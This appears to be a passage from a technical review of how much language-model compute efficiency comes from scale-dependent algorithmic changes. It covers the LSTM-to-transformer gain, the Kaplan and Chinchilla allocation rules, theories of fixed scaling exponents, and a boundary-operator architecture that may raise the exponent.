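A change can also depend on scale without altering the network at all. The switch from Kaplan's allocation of compute to Chinchilla's is an example. To calculate what it was worth, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the published Chinchilla formula is true and worked out the loss of a developer who follows Kaplan's rule. That rule lets N grow as C^0.73 but D only as C^0.27. Inserting both into the formula gives a loss above E of

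28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.076

The first term, the penalty for limited parameters, shrinks quickly. The penalty for limited data shrinks very slowly because the rule adds so little text. With the best allocation, both shrink as C^−0.154. The values in the table come from these formulas.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter, best allocation | Multiplier from switching |
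|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 193 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 23 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 2.8 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 0.34 | 78 | 7.3 |

Near 10^19 FLOPs the two rules nearly agree, so switching saves nothing. Below that, Kaplan's rule gives a model too much text, and above it far too little. The multiplier first falls and then rises, whereas a change of exponent would move it steadily in one direction. The architecture's own scaling law is the same throughout. What changes is how closely developers follow the best path through it. (At very large scale the data penalty dominates, and the mistake does come to resemble an exponent about half as large.)

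### Adding up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues combine these pieces to estimate that, at the scale of leading models in 2023 (roughly 10^22 FLOPs), a modern method needed 3,360 times less compute than an LSTM. Refinements since 2017 contribute a factor of 1.33. Mixture of experts contributes a factor of 2, which they took from other papers and assumed to be constant. Dividing both out leaves about 1,260 for the move to transformers and the better allocation together. Because gains multiply, it is natural to compare their shares by logarithm, which attributes 88% of the total to these two changes. The allocation formula gives a factor of about 3.4 at this scale, which leaves around 370 for the transformer itself.

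The assumption about mixture of experts probably understates the total. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research organization Forethought, cites the studies by Krajewski and Tian discussed in the previous section, which found larger gains that grow with compute. With Tian's factor of 7 in place of 2, the total would be nearly 12,000, and even more of it would depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer recipes may behave this way but leave them out because they came after the period in question.

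### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

Nobody has trained an LSTM that could confirm the factor of 3,360. Such a model would need more than 10^25 FLOPs to match a transformer trained with 10^22. Even the measured end of the range involves some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs nearly 10^18 FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 by the 6ND rule.

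The result is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in each direction and kept the losses at 10^16 FLOPs as measured, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents but not the coefficients, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer because the second calculation also moves the curves away from the measured losses. In both cases, most of the gain came from the two scale-dependent changes.

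A shift of 25% is much larger than the statistical error of the fits, but poor tuning could produce a shift that large. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling would take about eight times the compute, which equals the whole gap between LSTM and transformer at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but they concede that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

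Other choices in the experiment could have made the exponents differ more or less. The LSTM had one layer at every size, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every scale tested, but one layer might not still be best with a thousand times the compute. During training, gradients in the LSTM reached back only 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn about distant context. But all texts were only 128 tokens long, and if transformers gain mainly on later tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the gap would have been wider with longer texts.

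The direction of the result is still plausible, and evidence from speech models supports it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers have a steeper exponent than LSTMs there too. The transformer's advantage therefore appears to have grown with scale over the range in the experiments, and probably well beyond it. The factor of 3,360, however, is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

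### Earlier studies that found fixed exponents

Before these results, the usual view was that a better architecture does not change the scaling exponent. This view goes back to Joel Hestness and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that as training data grew, the loss of LSTMs and of recurrent highway networks fell with the same exponent. Switching the optimizer from SGD to Adam did not change the exponent either. But both architectures are recurrent and have a fixed-size memory, so the experiment compared two designs with the same weakness. A 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues included a hybrid of LSTM and transformer parts and again found little difference in the data exponent. That model kept some attention, which may be why it scaled like a transformer.

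Yi Tay and colleagues compared a wider range of architectures in 2022 and found that the best design at one scale was not always the best at another. This counts against the older view that designs differ only by a constant multiplier, because their ranking would then be the same at every scale. But the ranking can also change when the exponents are the same, because a poor recipe can do more harm at some scales than at others, as the allocation example shows.

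### A factor of 22,000 from published results

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated much greater progress. They relied mainly on published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage per year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14). Extended from 2014 to 2023, that trend gives a 22,000-fold reduction.

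Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that no pair of models in their data shows such a gain. Their method also attributes progress to the passage of time. Compute budgets grew over the same years, so if the transformer's advantage increases with compute, the fit attributes that increase to new ideas. They also tried versions with varying exponents, which fit the data almost as well as the main one. Published results of this kind are too noisy to separate the two explanations.

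For the transformer alone, Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), far below the 370 derived above. In their formula, a transformer lowers the part of the loss above E by the same percentage, 4.6%, at every scale, which rules out a larger exponent from the start. Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them an estimate of 60 for the transformer, but that number matches an older comparison on machine translation that Ho and colleagues only quote. Better training data and tokenizers could plausibly account for the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

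### How fast methods improve each year

A factor of 3,360 from 2012 to 2023 is an improvement of about 2.1 times a year, while Ho and colleagues' trend is close to 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists other, higher estimates, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year and intervals that reach from 1.5 to 200. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, now guesses 10 (80% interval 2 to 50), including gains from data and post-training, but considers the evidence shoddy. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and he doubts that new algorithms alone could explain that.

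*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the gains from better training recipes with those from better text. It combined a public recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and measured their accuracy on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better recipes reduced the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better text reduced it by a factor of 12.0. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, which is only a third of the product of the two separate gains. All the recipes were for transformers, so these figures exclude the large step from LSTMs. The low rate therefore fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements to the transformer add little at small scale. It is weaker evidence about leading models, since some of the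 recipe changes exist to keep very large runs stable.

Agreement between estimates can also be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three figures that imply similar halving times: Ho and colleagues' trend (8 months), Amodei's guess of 4x a year (6 months) and a third figure (7.5 months). It argues that they measure different things, and that the third concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

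The rate of progress measured for a set of models depends on the architecture they are compared with. Suppose that a developer invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by roughly 60% a year. Its efficiency relative to a dense transformer doesn't rise at all if, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the advantage is a constant factor of 2.

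### Who benefits from scale-dependent progress

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute and has benefited large developers more than small ones. Their fits imply that a 2017-style transformer is about 30 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM at 10^17 FLOPs, and more than 1,000 times at 10^22. Forethought uses the first version of their paper, which reported larger total gains, to compare growing compute with fixed compute. The efficiency gain over an LSTM by 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute follows its historical path, but 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOPs.

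The conclusion holds for the move to transformers, but less clearly for better data. A small developer can download a well-filtered collection of text, and the 12-fold gain from data appeared in models that cost very little to train. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Forethought cites a study that makes the stronger claim that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If filtering does matter less for large models, better filtering would favour small developers.

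Forethought also argues that if most gains need more compute, a cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than a steady threefold improvement per year implies. Restricting research on algorithms while letting compute grow would work poorly, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Epoch AI gives a reason not to rely too heavily on a cap, which is that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Its author thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

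## Whether architecture can change the scaling exponent

The transformer probably scaled with a larger exponent than the LSTM it replaced. Researchers disagree about whether changing the transformer could raise the exponent again. One paper from 2026 derives the exponents from properties that nearly all language models share, which implies that a better architecture could lower only the coefficients. Another reports that small changes to the transformer raise the exponent by about 5%, but it is unclear whether an effect of that size is real and whether it would last.

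### Why the data might set the exponent

Most theories of scaling laws start from the data. They treat language as a collection of skills, a few of which matter very often and most of which matter rarely, and assume that a model learns the common ones first. Suppose that the j-th most common skill contributes to the loss in proportion to j^(−b), with b above 1. Once a model has learned the first k skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to k^(−(b−1)). If each skill takes up q parameters, a model with N parameters learns N/q of them, and the loss above E is proportional to

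q^(b−1) / N^(b−1)

The exponent depends only on b, which describes the data. With b = 1.34, the exponent equals the published Chinchilla value of 0.34. An architecture that needs half as many parameters per skill lowers the coefficient by 21%, which has the same effect as doubling N, but it does not change the exponent.

Merrill and colleagues expect this kind of improvement from Olmo Hybrid. They argue that greater expressive power lowers the coefficients, even for tasks unrelated to the problems the model can newly express. In the example above, this could happen because parameters saved on one skill become available for others. But if the old architecture could not represent a skill at all, that skill's share of the loss would never go away, so it would count as part of E.

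The argument also assumes that the number of skills learned grows in proportion to N for every architecture. Wang drops this assumption. If the number grows as N^ρ, the exponent becomes ρ(b−1), and ρ can depend on the architecture and the optimizer. A model may also miss an early skill but learn many later ones. With b = 1.6 and an unbroken run of learned skills that grows as N^0.25, the exponent can lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on what the model learns beyond the first gap. These results are exact for an idealized model made of independent components, but no new training runs support them. They mean the data determines the exponent only if different architectures learn the skills in similar ways.

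Outside ordinary language modelling, some architectures have different exponents on the same task. Wang cites networks that predict the forces between atoms, whose exponents changed when the symmetries of the problem were built in. He also cites a study in which convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers on artificial languages whose nested structure suited convolution. In both cases the designers knew the structure of the task in advance, but it is less obvious what to build in for web text.

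### Three sources of error with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, also conclude that the exponents are fixed, but for a different reason. In their view, the exponents come from how neural networks learn, not from how common each skill is. They divide the loss above E into three parts:

- Unfinished training. As a model's predictions become more confident, the gradients from softmax shrink, so each further step helps less. This part falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps.
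- Limited width. A model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. The resulting error is proportional to 1/m, where m is the length of the vectors.
- Limited depth. The layers of trained transformers make small, similar corrections. If their errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/ℓ.

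With a constant learning rate and batch size, τ is proportional to the number of training tokens, D. The whole formula is then

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. The loss for a given N is lowest when width and depth stay in proportion as N grows. Both then grow as N^(1/3), and the width and depth terms in the loss shrink as N^(−1/3). With exponents of 1/3 for both parameters and data, the rule γ = αβ/(α + β) from the first section gives a compute exponent of 1/6, close to the 0.15 from the published Chinchilla values.

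Fixed exponents would still leave a lot of room for improvement. The formulas imply that the compute needed to reach a loss L is proportional to

c_m² c_ℓ c_D³ / (L − E)^6

Halving the depth coefficient c_ℓ therefore halves the compute, and halving the data coefficient c_D cuts it to an eighth. Liu and Gore expect mixture of experts and looping to change the coefficients, especially c_ℓ, but not the exponents, as long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same.

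### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of transformers. For Pythia, they measured the losses by running the released models on web text, and for Chinchilla and Farseer, they used losses from earlier work. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

| Exponent | Predicted | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or data | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
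| Width | 1 | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
| Depth | 1 | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Parameters | 0.33 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The evidence is strongest for training time and data. Cagnetta and colleagues instead predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, using a theory based on the statistics of language. According to Liu and Gore, this theory fits early training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, but not later training.

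The evidence for width and depth is weaker. The Pythia fit estimates three constants from only six models. In Farseer, width is always proportional to depth, so the data cannot separate their effects. Liu and Gore also left out 10 of 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of 404 Farseer points because they considered those runs too short for the formula to apply.

The parameter exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors below 1/3. Putting the freely fitted exponents into the formula for γ gives about 0.16 for both Chinchilla and Farseer, 4% below the predicted 1/6. This is good agreement for such a simple theory, but the 4% error is nearly as large as the change in exponent that the opposing paper reports. All three families are conventional dense transformers, so fits to them can be evidence that the exponent is similar across datasets and model sizes, but not that it would stay the same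 if the architecture changed. Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis and mention preliminary evidence that other sets of exponents exist.

### A boundary operator and a growing model

Chen and colleagues tested changes of architecture directly. They divided a transformer into opening, middle and closing layers, as in the looped models described earlier, and added what they call a boundary operator:

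BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the vector that reaches the boundary, Norm rescales it to a standard size, e is the output of the opening layers, and α is a constant. The model applies the operator before each run of the middle block and again before the closing layers. The operator adds no weight matrices and almost no computation.

They also made the model deeper during training, a method called model growth. Training starts with two middle blocks. Somewhere between half and four-fifths of the way through, they copy the trained blocks to make four, which then train separately. A version with shared weights instead increases the number of loops from two to four, which adds depth without adding parameters.

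The table gives compute multipliers relative to a standard transformer, all measured on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Two of the values at 10^18 FLOPs and one at 10^20 are calculated from ratios the paper reports.

| Design | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Second middle block, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, one middle block run twice | 1.10 | 1.26 |
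| Operator, two separate middle blocks | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growth from two to four loops | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, growth from two to four separate blocks | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gives a constant gain of 8%. The multiplier rises with compute when the operator is used, and it rises faster with growth. Looping twice adds almost nothing to the operator's gain, which fits the earlier finding that a repeated block is worth much less than a new one. Using separate weights instead of shared ones improves the multiplier by a roughly constant factor, so it changes the coefficient but not the exponent.

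The fitted exponents are 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for growth with separate blocks. On FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, they are 0.1095 and 0.1146. Each exponent has a standard error below 0.001, so the differences are large compared with the scatter around the fitted lines. The growing design also kept its advantage when Chen and colleagues measured training time instead of FLOPs.

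### Why depth might matter more at scale

Because each layer adds its output to the incoming vector, the vector grows from layer to layer. Each layer's output makes up a smaller share of it than the last, so late layers may barely change the prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest that this waste increases with depth. If so, a remedy would help more at larger scales, since they make their models deeper as compute grows.

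To test this idea, they converted the vector after each layer into a prediction and recorded the layer at which it came close to the final prediction. In two models trained with 10^20 FLOPs that ran the same number of layers, this happened at layer 20 without the operator and at layer 24 with it. When they scaled only the width and kept the depth fixed, the operator's gain became constant. Both results support the explanation, though the first relies on a rough measure that can miss unused layers in the middle of a network.

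Growth, which adds layers during training, needs another explanation. A model that runs 35 layers for the first 70% of its training tokens and 53 for the rest uses about 24% less compute than one that runs 53 throughout. The proportions are similar at every model size, so this saving alone would give a constant gain. The exponent can improve only if larger models need a smaller share of their layers early in training. Chen and colleagues think they do, because networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. They found that adding the layers too early or too late raised the loss, which shows that timing matters but not that the share needed early shrinks with model size.

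However, making the models deeper relative to their width, by halving the width-to-depth ratio from 128 to 64, gave no consistent improvement, and the operator's advantage then stopped growing over the measured range.

### The run with 7.4 billion parameters

To test the fitted law, Chen and colleagues trained a larger growing model on FineWeb-Edu. It grew from 5.0 billion to 7.4 billion parameters and used 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, about eight times as many as the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than predicted.

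The paper gives two very different estimates of the gain at this scale. One, based on the fitted laws, is that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss. This estimate isolates the effect of the architecture, but it relies on extrapolation because the researchers did not train a standard transformer of that size. Judging by the smaller models' losses, using 1.8 times as much compute at this scale would change the loss by only about 0.05 nats. The growing model's loss differed from its forecast by more than half that amount, and a standard transformer's loss might differ from its forecast by a similar amount in either direction.

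By the other estimate, the model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, with roughly 20 times less compute. The model scored 0.3865 on the Core benchmarks, and GPT-3 scored 0.3852. But GPT-3 was trained on different text with an older recipe, and its Core score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. If growth and the operator account for a factor of 1.8, the other differences account for about 10. When the curves are fitted to Core scores instead of loss, the new architecture accounts for a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, leaving at least 5 for the other differences. Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative, not controlled.

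Even if the larger exponent holds, the benefit grows slowly. The projected multiplier rises from 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs to 2.7 at 10^25, or about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Most of the benefit at 10^20 comes from a better coefficient, not the larger exponent. A 2.7-fold saving would be useful on a very large run, but several ordinary efficiency gains together could match it.

### Repeated text

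All these results are for models that see each piece of text once. Chen and colleagues also trained models for ten passes (epochs) over the same 100 million tokens. Large models then start to memorize the text, and their loss on new text gets worse.

Looping was more useful here. The best number of loops rose from 1.4 at the smallest compute budget to 6.7 at the largest, where looping lowered the loss by 0.11 nats compared with a single pass. With 2.2 times less compute, adding loops also matched the best loss reached by making the model larger and adjusting weight decay, the usual protection against memorization. Adding depth through separate weights did not help in the same way, so the benefit seems to come from running more layers without storing more parameters.

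The advantage depends on how scarce the text is. With 250 million tokens repeated four times, the best number of loops stayed between one and two, as it did with fresh text. Stronger weight decay also reduced the benefit of looping but did not remove it. The largest of these models had 1.4 billion parameters, or 14 for every unique token, a much higher ratio than in current practice.

Liu and Gore suggest that further progress may come from taking more training steps, possibly on reused text, instead of collecting more unique text. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this will be harder for models that store many parameters.

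### What a fair comparison requires

According to Wang, a fair comparison has to specify how parameters, unique text, training tokens and compute change with scale, since matching models on parameters tests something different from matching them on compute. Researchers should test their predictions at budgets they left out of the fit, repeat training runs, and account for the uncertainty in E, the coefficient and the exponent together. They should also check whether a shared exponent with different coefficients predicts the results just as well. Wang cites a study of optimizers by Volkova and colleagues, in which separate fits for each optimizer were unstable, while fits with shared exponents extrapolated better.

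Chen and colleagues meet several of these requirements by comparing designs at equal compute, tuning each one separately and using pairs that differ in a single feature. But they fit each scaling curve to seven or eight models, use the same value of E for every design, and include only the growing model in the large test run.

Tuning also remains a possible source of error. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, the growth in the multiplier amounts to a difference in loss of only about 0.02 nats. Setting the learning rate to twice or half its best value raised the standard transformer's loss by almost as much. The researchers derived their rule for reducing the learning rate in larger models from models with 210 to 330 million parameters, but applied it to models with up to 1.8 billion. The statistical error in the rule is too small to explain the result, but the rule might not hold over the whole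 range.

The choice of optimizer could matter too. Chen and colleagues used Muon for the weight matrices in every design. In a separate test, they found that Muon's advantage over Adam stayed constant when only width grew but shrank when depth grew as well. This qualifies the earlier estimate of a constant gain from Muon. It also raises the possibility that the boundary operator partly corrects a weakness of Muon in deep networks, in which case the operator would change the exponent less with Adam. Repeating the main comparison with Adam would test this.

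### Whether the two sides conflict

The two papers give different exponents even for the standard transformer. Liu and Gore predict 0.167, while Chen and colleagues measure 0.111. Much of this gap may come from the choice of E, since a lower E gives a smaller fitted exponent. The more important question is whether two designs can have different exponents under the same conditions.

Liu and Gore's theory does allow for this if a change of architecture alters one of the mechanisms behind the exponents. In their analysis, the depth error falls as 1/ℓ when layers average out one another's errors, but as 1/ℓ³ when each layer carries out the next small step of a single smooth computation. They find that current models follow the first pattern. If a new architecture followed the second, the part of the loss due to limited size would be

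c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ³

For a given number of parameters, the best shape keeps these two terms in proportion, so the width m has to grow as ℓ³. Since N is proportional to m²ℓ, it then grows as ℓ^7, and both terms shrink as N^(−3/7). Combining this with the data exponent of 1/3 gives

γ = (3/7 × 1/3) / (3/7 + 1/3) = 3/16

The compute exponent would rise from 0.167 to 0.188, an increase of 12.5%. The compute multiplier would grow by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute, three times as fast as in Chen and colleagues' projection.

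This might explain the boundary operator, whose effect depends on depth, although neither paper makes that inference. One weakness is that the exponent of 3/16 requires width to grow as the cube of depth, while Chen and colleagues keep the ratio of width to depth fixed. With a fixed ratio, the depth error soon becomes negligible, the width error dominates, and the exponent returns to 1/6.

A temporary effect could still account for everything measured so far. In Liu and Gore's formula, limited depth causes one-sixth of the loss above E in a model with the best shape and training length. Removing that part completely would give a multiplier of (6/5)^6, or about 3. A design that removed it gradually would have a rising multiplier over several orders of magnitude of compute, even if its final exponent were no larger than the standard transformer's. The projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs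 is still below this limit, so measurements at larger scales might not show whether the effect is temporary until training runs exceed that size. A test requiring less compute would vary width and depth separately in small models with the boundary operator and measure whether their depth error falls as 1/ℓ or as 1/ℓ³.
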